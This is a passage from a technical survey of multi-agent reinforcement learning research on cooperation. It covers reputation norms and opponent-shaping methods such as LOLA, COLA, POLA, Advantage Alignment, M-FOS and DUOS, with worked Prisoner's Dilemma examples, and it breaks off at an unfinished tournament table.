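In the calculations, a majority could cooperate despite a defecting minority, but a minority couldn't sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority defected. This is probably because minority agents mostly meet members of the majority, so a good reputation earns them little if the majority never helps. Cooperation could also be fair or unfair depending on the norm, so one group may receive less help even when the overall cooperation rate is high. The Q-learners cooperated less on average than in the calculations, and fewer norms led them to fair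 cooperation. When helping brought only a small benefit, they needed some cooperators at the start.

### Learning the reputation rule as well

In these experiments, a designer chose the norm. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, present COOPER, a method in which each agent learns its own way of judging others. Every agent gives each of the others a score between −1 and 1, starting at 0. One round works like this:

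1. The agent combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network, which represents gossip.
2. It chooses an action, taking into account its partner's score and how others seem to see the agent itself.
3. It updates the partner's score based on their last two interactions.

Training adjusts all three steps to increase the agent's reward from the game. A score is therefore useful only if it helps the agent decide how to act, and the meaning of "good" is not fixed in advance.

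Song and colleagues tested groups of ten agents in the donation game and the Coin Game, on three kinds of network. They report that COOPER agents adapted to existing reputation systems, and that groups of them developed shared norms and cooperation together. These results are more encouraging than the earlier failures with reputation alone. However, the agents didn't learn purely from the game's rewards, although Song and colleagues claim they did. The training objective also penalizes an agent for moving away from its neighbours' average opinion during gossip, which pushes the group towards a common standard. The method also assumes that agents gossip honestly, although a selfish agent might gain by lying to damage a rival's reputation.

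### Fewer attacks, or only less free-riding?

Most of this evidence concerns free-riding. In the donation game, the worst an agent can do is refuse to help, so the game can't show whether reputation prevents attacks. The Coin Game is closer to a test of aggression, because an agent can gain by taking its co-player's coins. Tang and colleagues' agents learned not to take them, so punishment can stop learners from harming each other for gain. But a fixed rule determined when to impose fines, so the agents couldn't use them to attack each other.

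Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents could punish anyone, but under direct punishment they learned to spare cooperators, so unprovoked attacks declined. Attacking a cooperator reduced the attacker's reward by 10 and brought no immediate gain, so the agents only gave up something that lowered their own reward. None of the punishment experiments isolated retaliation. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents, for example, decided whom to punish based on moves in the Prisoner's Dilemma and couldn't see who had punished them.

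The games that Vinitsky and colleagues used are a harder test, because disabling a rival leaves more food for the attacker. With learned norms, the total number of zaps stayed about the same in Allelopathic Harvest and rose in Cleanup. Agents became more likely to zap free-riders than to zap those doing the approved work, but there were also fewer free-riders, so agents that complied may have suffered as many attacks as before. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the classifiers may at first have learned a pattern as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry. If so, the intrinsic reward would have encouraged these attacks.

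## Can an agent steer how another agent learns?

A naive learner's co-players affect what it learns. An agent that knows this can act so that the learner comes to do something useful to the agent. Researchers call this opponent shaping, even in mixed-motive games. It requires no concern for others. LIO shapes learners by giving them rewards, whereas the methods below use only the agent's ordinary actions.

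### Why shaping requires memory

In the one-shot running example, let the agent cooperate with probability p and its co-player with probability q. The co-player's expected payoff is

1 + 3p − q.

As before, raising q lowers the co-player's payoff by the same amount whatever p is, so a naive co-player learns to defect. Cooperating more raises the co-player's payoff but doesn't change what it learns, because the cross-derivative of that payoff with respect to p and q is zero.

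Now let the two play repeatedly, and let the agent follow a simple rule. If the co-player cooperated in the last round, the agent cooperates with probability k, and otherwise it defects. When the co-player cooperates in a share q of rounds, the agent cooperates in a share kq, so the average payoffs are

agent: 1 + (3 − k)q
co-player: 1 + (3k − 1)q.

The co-player's payoff now rises with q when k is above 1/3. A naive learner then increases q until it always cooperates, and the average payoffs become 4 − k for the agent and 3k for the co-player.

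| k | What the co-player learns | Agent's payoff | Co-player's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 | Cooperate | 3.6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.6 | Cooperate | 3.4 | 1.8 | 5.2 |
| 0.8 | Cooperate | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 1 | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 |

(These are averages over a long game. With a discount factor γ the threshold is 1/(3γ), because the co-player gives something up now and gets it back a round later.)

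At k = 1 the rule is tit-for-tat and the outcome is fair. At k = 0.4 the rule is extortion. Cooperating is still the co-player's best reply, but the agent keeps 2.6 of the 2.8 that the pair gains over mutual defection. William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies of this kind.

Extortion works only on a co-player that gives in. If the co-player refused to cooperate, it would lose 0.2 per round while the agent would lose 2.6, so a stubborn co-player is in a strong position. If both agents use k = 0.4, each cooperates 40% as often as the other just did. Cooperation then dies out, and both end up with a payoff of 1 per round.

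### How LOLA shapes a naive learner

The rule above was chosen by hand. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that lets an agent find such rules by gradient steps. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the parameters of the agent's and the co-player's policies, V¹ and V² for their expected returns, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for slopes with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The update follows from three steps:

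1. The agent assumes that its co-player is about to take one naive learning step of size η, so that θ₂ changes by Δθ₂ = η∇₂V².
2. It evaluates its own return after that step, V¹(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small step this is approximately V¹ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V¹.
3. It works out how this quantity changes with θ₁, bearing in mind that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ too. (Foerster and colleagues treat ∇₂V¹ as fixed here.)

With a step size δ for the agent itself, the result is

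change in θ₁ = δ · [∇₁V¹ + η(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V²].

The first term is the naive update. The second, the shaping term, is the product of how much the agent gains when the co-player's policy moves and how much the agent can redirect that movement. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) distinguishes shaping from anticipating the co-player's step. An agent that only anticipates computes its best response to the co-player's next policy, without trying to influence that policy.

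In the running example, let the agent's only parameter be k and the co-player's be q. The bracket becomes

−q + 3η(3 − k).

Raising k by 1 lowers the agent's payoff by q, because the agent reciprocates cooperation more often. But it also increases the co-player's incentive to cooperate by 3, and each extra unit of the co-player's cooperation adds 3 − k to the agent's payoff.

The outcome depends on η. With η = 0.1 against a naive co-player, k and q circle around 1/3 and 0.8. The agent then earns about 3.1 and the co-player about 1, which is no more than it would get from mutual defection. With η = 0.2, k rises to 1 and both earn 3. But this fair outcome depends on an error. Once the co-player always cooperates, raising k can't make it cooperate more, yet the approximation in step 2 is still calculated as if it could. An agent that calculated correctly would lower k to just above 1/3.

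### LOLA's early results

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each agent gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs with exact gradients, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When they had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they played it 66% of the time and averaged −1.17.

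The table shows what an agent earned against each kind of co-player in a related test.

| | Co-player is naive | Co-player uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Agent uses LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

A selfish owner would choose LOLA in both columns, which isn't true of most of the built-in preferences discussed earlier. A naive learner also did better with a LOLA agent than with another naive learner, though not as well as the LOLA agent did. Foerster and colleagues then tried to exploit LOLA with a second-order version, which assumes that its co-player uses LOLA. It earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than LOLA earned against the same opponent.

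In the Coin Game, naive learners picked up coins indiscriminately, whereas about 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This result was important at the time because the agents learned to reciprocate without being programmed to. But reaching 80% required each agent to have access to the other's neural network. When agents instead had to model each other from observed actions, the figure fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from indiscriminate play.

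The fitted model adds noise, and so does the shaping term, which contains second derivatives that agents in any large game have to estimate from samples. Higher-order versions need third derivatives or more, and Foerster and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates makes these versions hard to use.

### When both agents shape

A LOLA agent assumes that its co-player is a naive learner, which is false if the co-player also uses LOLA. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant" because each agent expects to steer the other without having to adapt.

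The Tandem game shows the damage. Two agents choose numbers x and y, and their losses are

(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

Suppose two agents choose numbers x and y. Each wants its own number to be high, but both suffer if the total is high. Naive learners, which ignore each other's learning, settle where x + y = 1, with a combined loss of 0. A LOLA agent raises its number because it expects the other to respond by lowering its own. When both agents do this, the original LOLA update settles at x + y = 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the size of the learning step each expects the other to take. With η = 0.1, the total is 1.25 and the combined loss is 0.625, so the pair does worse than naive learners. Something similar happens in Chicken, where Willi and colleagues found that two agents using the approximate LOLA update crash.

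Each agent could assume that the other uses LOLA, then that the other assumes this too, and so on, but the resulting sequence of updates may not converge. Willi and colleagues show that, in the Tandem game with a step size of 1, the updates roughly double in size with each level.

Their method, COLA, skips the sequence and looks directly for updates that are consistent with each other. Let L¹ and L² be the agents' losses, f₁ and f₂ the rules that give their updates, and α the step size. The rules are consistent if

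f₁ = −α∇₁L¹(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)
f₂ = −α∇₂L²(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂).

Each update is then the right response to the update that the other agent actually makes. COLA represents f₁ and f₂ with neural networks, draws many pairs of policies at random, and trains the networks to reduce the difference between the two sides of the equations. This requires no derivatives higher than second order. The agents use the learned rules to play the game only after this training.

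COLA converged over a wider range of step sizes than LOLA. In an Ultimatum game, one player offers to split $10 either 5–5 or 8–2 in its own favour, and the other can reject an unfair offer, which leaves both with nothing. At a high step size, COLA was the only method tested that reliably led to the fair split. At a low step size, every method led to the unfair split. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, all methods ended in defection at a step size of 0.03, but at 1.0 COLA came close to the best total return with a noisy strategy similar to tit-for-tat. An agent that expects its co-player to learn slowly has little reason to teach it. In the running example, the co-player would cooperate only about a quarter of the time with η = 0.03.

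Consistency did not eliminate the arrogant behavior. Researchers had suspected that LOLA overshoots in the Tandem game because of its false assumption, but Willi and colleagues disproved this. With a step size of 0.1, one consistent pair of rules settles at a total of about 1.17, which is better than LOLA's 1.25 but still worse than 1. Each agent now correctly predicts that the other will partly give way if pushed. A separate method, Stable Opponent Shaping, guarantees convergence to stable points such as x + y = 1, but it relies on an ad hoc correction to the LOLA update, and its agents still have false beliefs about each other.

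### The same policy, a different update

LOLA has another fault, unrelated to false beliefs, which is that its update depends on how the policies are written as numbers. In the running example, suppose that the co-player adjusts the log-odds of cooperating instead of the probability q. The policies and payoffs are the same, but the shaping term shrinks by a factor of [q(1 − q)]², which is at most 1/16. With η = 0.2, k = 1/3 and q = 1/2, the bracket in the LOLA update changes from 1.1 to −0.4, so the agent becomes less reciprocal instead of more. A larger η could make up for this at one value of q, but not at every value.

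Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) identified this problem in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* and showed that it matters in practice. They gave a neural network two different sets of weights that produced identical policies, and after a single LOLA update the two policies were very different. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA usually learns tit-for-tat when the policy is a table of probabilities, but often ends in unconditional defection when the policy is a neural network. LOLA also failed when the table's entries were merely mixed by an invertible linear transformation.

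The problem is worse when the agent has to model its co-player from observed actions, because many networks fit those actions equally well and the LOLA update depends on which one the agent chooses.

In POLA, their alternative, the agent picks its new policy by minimizing

own loss after the co-player's response + β × distance between new and old policy.

The agent assumes that the co-player responds by solving a similar problem. "Distance" means how much the action probabilities differ, and β sets how strongly the agent avoids large changes. Every term depends on the policies' behavior, not their parameters, so Zhao and colleagues can prove that identical policies lead to identical updates, provided that each minimization has a single solution.

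Solving the nested problem exactly is usually infeasible. Practical versions take many small gradient steps for the agent, differentiating each through one or more simulated learning steps of the co-player. The version for larger games also needs a simulator of the environment. Zhao and colleagues report that POLA reached reciprocal cooperation considerably more often than LOLA in several games, including when agents had to model each other. This is probably the most useful fix to LOLA, because real agents are neural networks, but it adds computation to an update that already requires a lot.

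### Steering through the co-player's values

LOLA and its successors simulate changes to the co-player's parameters. LOQA, which Milad Aghajohari and others proposed in 2024, more simply assumes that a co-player takes an action more often when it expects a higher return from it. The probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of its Q-value, or expected return, and these Q-values depend on how the agent will respond.

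In the running example with γ = 0.9, a co-player facing the k-rule expects cooperation to earn 0.9 × 3k − 1 more than defection. If the agent never reciprocates (k = 0), the difference is −1 and the co-player cooperates 27% of the time. If k = 1, the difference is 1.7 and the co-player cooperates 85% of the time. Without knowing anything about the co-player's parameters or learning rate, the agent can see that raising k makes the co-player more cooperative.

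Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce this idea to a change in the advantage that a policy-gradient learner uses, meaning how much better things turned out than it expected. Let A¹ be the agent's advantage and A² the co-player's. Advantage Alignment replaces the agent's advantage at step t with

A* = A¹(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−j) A¹(j)] · A²(t),

where the sum runs over all earlier steps j < t. The parts work as follows:

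- A¹(t) is the ordinary advantage, so an agent with β = 0 is a naive learner.
- The bracket adds up the agent's own past advantages, with recent ones counting most. It is positive if the agent has been doing better than expected.
- A²(t) is the co-player's advantage at the current step. It is positive if the co-player does better than expected now.
- β sets the weight of the shaping term. It stands for how strongly the co-player responds to differences in value.

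The extra term favours actions that help the co-player when the agent has been doing well, and actions that hurt the co-player when the agent has been doing badly. It does this because the co-player's earlier actions affected the agent's past advantages. Rewarding the co-player after a helpful action raises the value of that action, so the co-player will take it more often.

In the running example, suppose both agents have cooperated half the time, so each expects 2 per round, and only immediate payoffs count. After a round of mutual cooperation, the agent has got 3, 1 more than expected. Cooperating again would lower its own payoff by 1 and raise the co-player's by 3. With γ = 0.9, the modified advantage of cooperating over defecting is therefore −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3β, or −1 + 2.43β, so the agent learns to cooperate if β is above about 0.41. After mutual defection, it has got 1 less than expected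 and the same calculation gives −1 − 2.43β, so it learns to defect, which is a form of reciprocity.

Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA and LOQA contain products of advantages of the same kind, under certain assumptions about the policies. They also state that the extra term never moves agents away from a Nash equilibrium, because all advantages are zero there. This is right when no agent randomizes. The argument has a gap for equilibria with random choices, where each agent is indifferent between its own actions but not between its co-player's. The guarantee also doesn't ensure cooperation, because always defecting is an equilibrium and agents that have settled there will stay.

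### How well Advantage Alignment worked

In a 16-round Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that remembered the whole game learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the Coin Game, they cooperated with one another and with unconditional cooperators, and scripted defectors couldn't exploit them. LOQA did about as well in that game.

Duque and colleagues also designed a bargaining game whose continuous actions would make LOQA hard to use. Two agents each claim between 0 and 5 of every item, and each receives a share in proportion to its claim. Each item is worth 5 to one agent and 1 to the other. Suppose there are two items, and each agent values a different one more. If both agents claim 5 of the item they value more and 1 of the other, they get about 4.33 each. If both claim 5 of both items, they get 3 each. If only one claims 5 of both, it gets 4.67 and the other gets 2.67, so the game is a Prisoner's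 Dilemma.

Agents trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard policy-gradient algorithm, claimed everything. PPO agents trained on the sum of their rewards made modest claims when paired with each other, but selfish agents exploited them. Advantage Alignment agents cooperated with each other and did reasonably well against a scripted defector. Training was unstable, however, and Duque and colleagues selected the best version of the agents from each run instead of the final one.

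The largest test was a seven-agent Harvest game from Melting Pot, where agents see only part of the map, as raw pixels. Five copies of the trained agent played alongside two greedy agents. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an exploiter trained for the purpose scores 1, the Advantage Alignment agents scored 1.63, ordinary PPO agents 0.94, and PPO agents with summed rewards 0.39. Duque and colleagues chose the best of ten training runs for this comparison, so a typical run may score lower.

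The agents' learned behaviour depended on β. At 0.5, most runs produced agents that ate as fast as possible. At 1, agents each guarded a bush, zapped anyone who came near and ate with moderate restraint, much like the territorial agents in Perolat and colleagues' commons game. These bush guards earned the score of 1.63. At 2, agents moved around the map and ate only some of the apples on each bush. They had the highest collective return when playing among themselves, but greedy outsiders could exploit them. The best weight therefore depended on whether the agents had selfish neighbours.

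### Shaping investors and companies

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) applied Advantage Alignment to InvestESG, a simulated economy exposed to climate change. The default simulation covers 100 years and has five companies and three investors. Each year, companies decide how much of their capital to spend on reducing climate risk (mitigation), and investors decide which companies to fund. Heat waves, heavy rain and droughts destroy capital and become less likely as total mitigation spending grows.

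Whether this is a social dilemma depends on how effective mitigation is. If it achieves very little, nobody should pay for it. If it is extremely effective, even a selfish company gains by paying. In between, a company loses by mitigating even though the group gains. Duque and colleagues prove that this middle range exists in a simplified version where investors never move their money and no one has mitigated before.

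The full simulator showed no sign of a dilemma at its default setting. Even investors trained to care almost exclusively about companies' environmental scores produced about the same total wealth as profit-seeking ones. The differences became clear only when mitigation was made 70 times as effective, so the experiments were run with that value.

There, Advantage Alignment agents achieved more total wealth than PPO agents, with or without environmental incentives, and spread capital more evenly between companies. PPO agents that maximized everyone's summed rewards also did worse once there were more than two companies and two investors, whereas Advantage Alignment kept working with up to ten agents. Duque and colleagues suspect that the credit assignment problem caused these PPO agents' poorer results.

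It is less clear that the agents overcame free-riding. Selfish agents in this kind of dilemma would be expected to spend too little on mitigation, but the PPO agents spent more than the Advantage Alignment agents. The Advantage Alignment agents reached the same low climate risk by investing at the few moments when risk was rising, so their advantage seems to lie partly in better timing. The training also differed. All companies in the Advantage Alignment runs shared one set of parameters and all investors shared another, while each PPO agent had its own because sharing made the PPO results worse.

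The 70-fold change also limits what policymakers can learn from the study. The simulator's designers had calibrated the cost of mitigation so that keeping warming to 1.5°C would take about $2.3 trillion a year. The experiments show that shaping can help when mitigation is far cheaper than that.

Advantage Alignment tends to find cooperative outcomes, possibly in part because its agents are briefly somewhat altruistic early in training. An agent judges its advantages against a learned estimate of its return. While its policy is improving, this estimate lags behind, so the agent keeps doing better than expected and the bracket in the formula is positive on average. The agent then treats its co-players' gains as partly its own. In the running example, cooperation would be the better action whenever this temporary weight on the co-player's advantage exceeded 1/3, the same ratio as under reward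 exchange. The weight fades to zero as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents may have learned to reciprocate. No experiment has yet isolated this effect, for example by training with more accurate estimates.

### What a shaping agent has to know

The newer methods require less information about the co-player, but none of them works without any.

| Method | How the agent assumes its co-player behaves | What it needs to know about the co-player |
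|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Takes one naive learning step | Parameters (or a fitted model), rewards, learning rate |
| COLA | Shapes the agent in return | Parameters, rewards, learning rate |
| POLA | Improves its policy without moving far | Policy (or a fitted model), rewards |
| LOQA | Prefers actions with higher expected return | Actions and rewards |
| Advantage Alignment | Prefers actions with higher expected return | Actions and rewards |

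Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* that all these methods need such information every time the agent updates its policy, so an agent that keeps learning after deployment would still need it then. Agents with different owners would rarely have it, which is also a problem for built-in preferences that compare rewards. For instance, in the original version of the bargaining game, each agent knows only what the items are worth to itself. The Advantage Alignment experiments used a version in which these values are public, because the Advantage Alignment agents would otherwise have had an unfair advantage over the PPO agents.

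## Can agents learn to shape one another without being told how the others learn?

LOLA and its successors require an agent to know its co-player's rewards, and some also require the co-player's parameters and learning rate. An agent could instead discover by trial and error how its behaviour affects what the co-player learns, just as it discovers how its actions affect the environment.

### A game made of many episodes

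As with LIO's payments, the benefit of teaching a co-player may come only several episodes later, too late for an ordinary learner to get credit for it. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, solve this by defining a larger game in which each step is a whole episode. Their method, M-FOS, works as follows:

1. The M-FOS agent meets a co-player with a random policy, and they play an episode.
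2. The co-player updates its policy with its own learning rule.
3. A neural network chooses the M-FOS agent's policy for the next episode.
4. They continue for 100 episodes. The M-FOS agent's return is its total reward over all of them.
5. A standard algorithm such as PPO adjusts the network to increase this total, and the agent meets a new co-player.

The co-player's learning rule is now part of the environment, and it stays the same from one co-player to the next. Single-agent methods therefore work again, and they don't need derivatives of the co-player's update. The agent can also plan 100 updates ahead, compared with only one for LOLA.

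M-FOS needs a great deal of practice. When Lee and colleagues reproduced it in matrix games, they trained each agent on about four million of these 100-episode sequences. Nobody tells the agent how its co-players learn, but it has to practise on co-players that learn in the same way. In matrix games, it also sees both players' exact policies after each episode.

### M-FOS exploits learners and cooperates with itself

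Lu and colleagues used the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as the original LOLA experiments: each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. The table shows average rewards per round, with the agent's own reward listed first.

| | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS | −0.51, −2.14 | −0.73, −2.09 | −1.01 each |
| LOLA | −1.30, −1.52 | −1.09 each | −1.09 each |

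Against a naive learner, the M-FOS agent played tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative. The agent then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection. The learner took only one gradient step per episode, so it went on cooperating for a while after defection had become its best reply. The learner got a payoff of −2.14, less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. Strict extortion can't push a learner that low, because cooperating has to remain the learner's best reply.

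To check this explanation, Lu and colleagues let the co-player see the M-FOS agent's next policy and compute a best reply before playing. The M-FOS agent then learned almost exactly the extortion strategies that Press and Dyson had described, and still earned −0.71.

The result against LOLA is less reliable. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two algorithms and reported the better score for each pairing. When trained with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks, M-FOS exploited LOLA as shown in the table. When it was trained with PPO, M-FOS and LOLA scored −1.03 and −1.02, close to mutual cooperation.

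When two M-FOS agents train together, they are again independent learners, now in a larger game, and can still settle on a bad equilibrium. Lu and colleagues therefore first trained M-FOS agents only with naive learners, then gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. The agents ended up playing mostly tit-for-tat. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), this kind of self-play produces reciprocity, whereas training against naive learners commonly produces exploitation.

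### One memory for playing and shaping

M-FOS needs one network to choose policies between episodes and, in larger games, another to play. SHAPER, introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023), replaces both with a single recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. It keeps this memory from one episode to the next and clears it only when a new co-player arrives. This lets the agent use only its own observations to respond both to what its co-player just did and to how the co-player has changed over many episodes.

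In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a limited number of rounds, SHAPER earned −0.1 per round against a naive learner, which earned −2.8. This is almost complete exploitation, since a lone defector gets 0 and its victim gets −3. M-FOS earned −0.6 in the same test.

SHAPER's co-player did much better in a grid version of the game, where agents collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When two agents interact, the mix of coins each one holds sets its probability of cooperating. Two naive learners earned about 5.6 each per episode, while SHAPER earned 22.4 and its naive co-player 21.5. In the early episodes, SHAPER picked up nearly all the coins, especially the "defect" ones. This left the co-player with "cooperate" coins, which earned it some reward, so it learned to prefer them.

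Khan and colleagues also found that the Coin Game is a poor test of shaping methods, though it is commonly used as one. A trained agent can grab every coin before a beginner reaches it, so the beginner never learns. An agent can also often tell from the positions of agents and coins who has just defected, so it can retaliate without memory. The Good Shepherd, a memoryless method by Balaguer and others, did about as well in the game as SHAPER. Lu and colleagues had reported that M-FOS exploited a PPO learner in the Coin Game and cooperated with itself. But when Lee and colleagues reran the self-play training with the original code, only one of three runs reached their target.

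### Why learning to extort can lead to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), by Alexander Meulemans and others, offers an explanation of why agents trained to exploit learners end up cooperating with each other. It introduces COALA-PG, a policy-gradient method that treats a co-player's entire learning process as one long episode. COALA-PG agents shaped naive learners better than agents trained with earlier methods did. When a COALA-PG agent trained against an M-FOS agent, the two learned to cooperate, with average rewards of 0.850 and 0.853.

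Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, summarise the explanation in three steps:

1. The best strategy against a naive learner is extortion, so an agent that trains with naive learners learns to extort.
2. When two such agents meet, each pushes the other to learn to cooperate more.
3. Agents therefore need a mixed population. Naive learners teach them to extort, and other shaping agents turn extortion into cooperation.

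The running example shows how this can work. Let each agent cooperate with probability a after its co-player defects and a + k after its co-player cooperates, so k measures how strongly it reciprocates. If an agent cooperates in a share x of rounds, its average payoff over a long game is

1 + 3a′ + (3k′ − 1)x,

where a′ and k′ belong to the co-player. As before, cooperating more is worthwhile whenever k′ is above 1/3.

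Two learners that start with little reciprocity are below this threshold, so each gains by cooperating less and neither has a reason to raise k. Facing a naive learner gives an agent a reason to raise k above 1/3, because it can then teach the naive learner to cooperate. But an agent that faces only naive learners has no reason to raise k much further.

If two extortioners with k = 0.4 and a = 0 meet and neither changes, cooperation dies out and each gets 1 per round, as the previous section showed. If they keep learning, each gains by cooperating more often, because a cooperative move loses it 1 but brings back 1.2. Each can cooperate more by raising a or k, and this continues until both always cooperate and get 3 per round.

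Experiments by Lee and colleagues support training with both kinds of partner. They scored each method on how well it did against a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where 0 was the score of the worst method in their tournament and 1 that of the best. M-FOS agents trained only with naive learners scored 0.005, no better than naive learners (0.031). M-FOS agents that gradually switched to self-play during training scored 1.028.

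However, their reconstruction of COALA-PG recovered almost none of the cooperation reported with a mixed population, though it did shape naive learners as expected. No code for COALA-PG was available, so the reconstruction may be at fault.

### Learning within a single game

M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG separate naive learners, which update often, from shaping agents, which update only after watching a naive learner for many episodes. Weis and colleagues argue that one agent can fill both roles. Through in-context learning, an agent whose network has a memory can work out during a game what kind of co-player it faces and adapt its behaviour without changing its weights. Such an agent learns within a single game, so others can exploit it, but over the longer course of training its weights can also change so that it exploits others.

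The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma and remembered the whole game. In each round, each agent got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the co-player's by 2, so it is worthwhile only if the co-player's k is above 1/2. This is a harder case than the running example.

Each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was never told which kind of partner it had. Most random strategies don't reward cooperation. If they reacted only to the agent's last move, cooperating would be the better long-run reply to just one in eight of them. So an agent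 has to test its partner to learn how to respond.

Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. One was a standard actor-critic method called A2C. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), uses a network that predicts both players' moves and the rewards:

1. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate 15 rounds ahead for each possible action.
2. It takes the probabilities that the network predicts for its own action and shifts them towards the action with the higher simulated return.
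3. After 20,000 games, it trains a new network on all the games so far. It repeats the whole process 30 times.

With both algorithms, agents learned to cooperate with each other on average over ten random seeds. They received no reward for their co-player's gains and had no access to its parameters or learning rule.

### Removing variety or revealing identities

Weis and colleagues then removed the fixed strategies, so that agents trained only with other learners. (For PPI, they also used random moves as the initial training data, instead of games between random strategies.) The agents ended up defecting. The three-step explanation predicts this, because the agents had no reason to learn to adapt to a partner within a game.

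In another test, the population stayed mixed, but each agent was told at the start whom it was facing. It received the five probabilities of a fixed strategy, or a flag if its partner was a learner. Cooperation collapsed here too. The agents still met just as many kinds of partner, so variety alone isn't enough. An agent that knows its partner is a learner can treat games with learners as a separate problem, which is effectively the same as playing in a population without fixed strategies.

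These two tests don't rule out a simpler explanation. Some fixed strategies reciprocate, and the best reply to them is to cooperate. An agent that can't distinguish a learner from a fixed reciprocator may cooperate with both, without any extortion. Early in training, agents defected heavily against fixed strategies that didn't resemble tit-for-tat, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Testing the steps one at a time

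The staged experiments are better evidence for the role of extortion. Weis and colleagues built up the proposed mechanism one stage at a time.

A PPI agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify a new strategy and move to the best reply within a single game. A new agent, trained against this one with its weights frozen, learned to extort it. Finally, two agents that had learned to extort were trained against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and training reinforced the change until both cooperated. This last stage included no fixed strategies, so neither agent could have mistaken the other for one that it still met in training.

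The results with A2C were less clear. The new agent earned about 1.25 per round against its frozen partner, compared with about 0.9 for PPI, but its irregular behaviour suggested that it had found a quirk of that partner. When two such agents trained together, they moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they then fell back into defection. A2C agents in the mixed population had converged to cooperation, so continued contact with fixed strategies may help stabilise it.

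The fixed length of the games raises another doubt. If both agents know that round 100 is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and by the same reasoning they have none in any earlier round. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end. More capable agents might learn to count the rounds, and the experiments don't show what would happen then. The paper also proves that PPI training has stable points under certain assumptions, but not that agents cooperate at them.

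### DUOS: discovering the update rule itself

In all these methods, whatever an agent has learned about shaping is buried in the network that also plays or chooses its policy. Lee and colleagues instead train a separate network to serve as the agent's learning rule. Their method is called DUOS. In a matrix game, an agent that uses the rule plays matches of 20 rounds and changes its policy after each one:

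1. For the opening and for each possible outcome of the previous round, it records how often the situation came up, how often the co-player cooperated, its own probability of cooperating and its average reward.
2. The rule network receives these figures and the agent's own payoff table. It also has a memory of earlier matches. Its output is a change in the log-odds of cooperating in each situation.
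3. The agent adjusts its policy to match, and the next match begins.

Once trained, the rule needs no information about the co-player's rewards, policy or learning method. To train it, Lee and colleagues add random noise to the changes it produces. If a change leads to higher returns than three other runs from the same starting point, they adjust the network to make such changes more likely. They train the rule to maximize the agent's return over a "lifetime" of 100 matches, with extra weight on the early ones so that it works quickly.

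In the initial training, lifetimes against a copy of the same rule received 40% of the weight, and lifetimes against naive learners received another 40%. Partners that almost always cooperate and partners that almost always defect received 10% each. This mixture contains both pressures from the three-step explanation.

Lee and colleagues then ran six more rounds of training to try to make the rule harder to exploit. In each round, they froze the rule and trained a new opponent, called an exploiter, to earn as much as possible against it. The exploiter could see the DUOS agent's current policy before choosing its own. The researchers then continued training the rule on a mixture of 30% self-play, 25% naive learners, 30% exploiters and 15% fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat.

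The exploiter rounds clearly helped in Matching Pennies, a zero-sum game where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. A newly trained exploiter's advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144 per round. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it fell only from 0.106 to 0.078, a drop that could be due to chance, and the rule's tournament score hardly changed.

### How DUOS did in the tournament

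Lee and colleagues compared DUOS with other methods in five games. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as the running example, except that a lone defector gets 5 instead of 4.

| Game | Rule trained on | Rank of DUOS |
|---|---|---|
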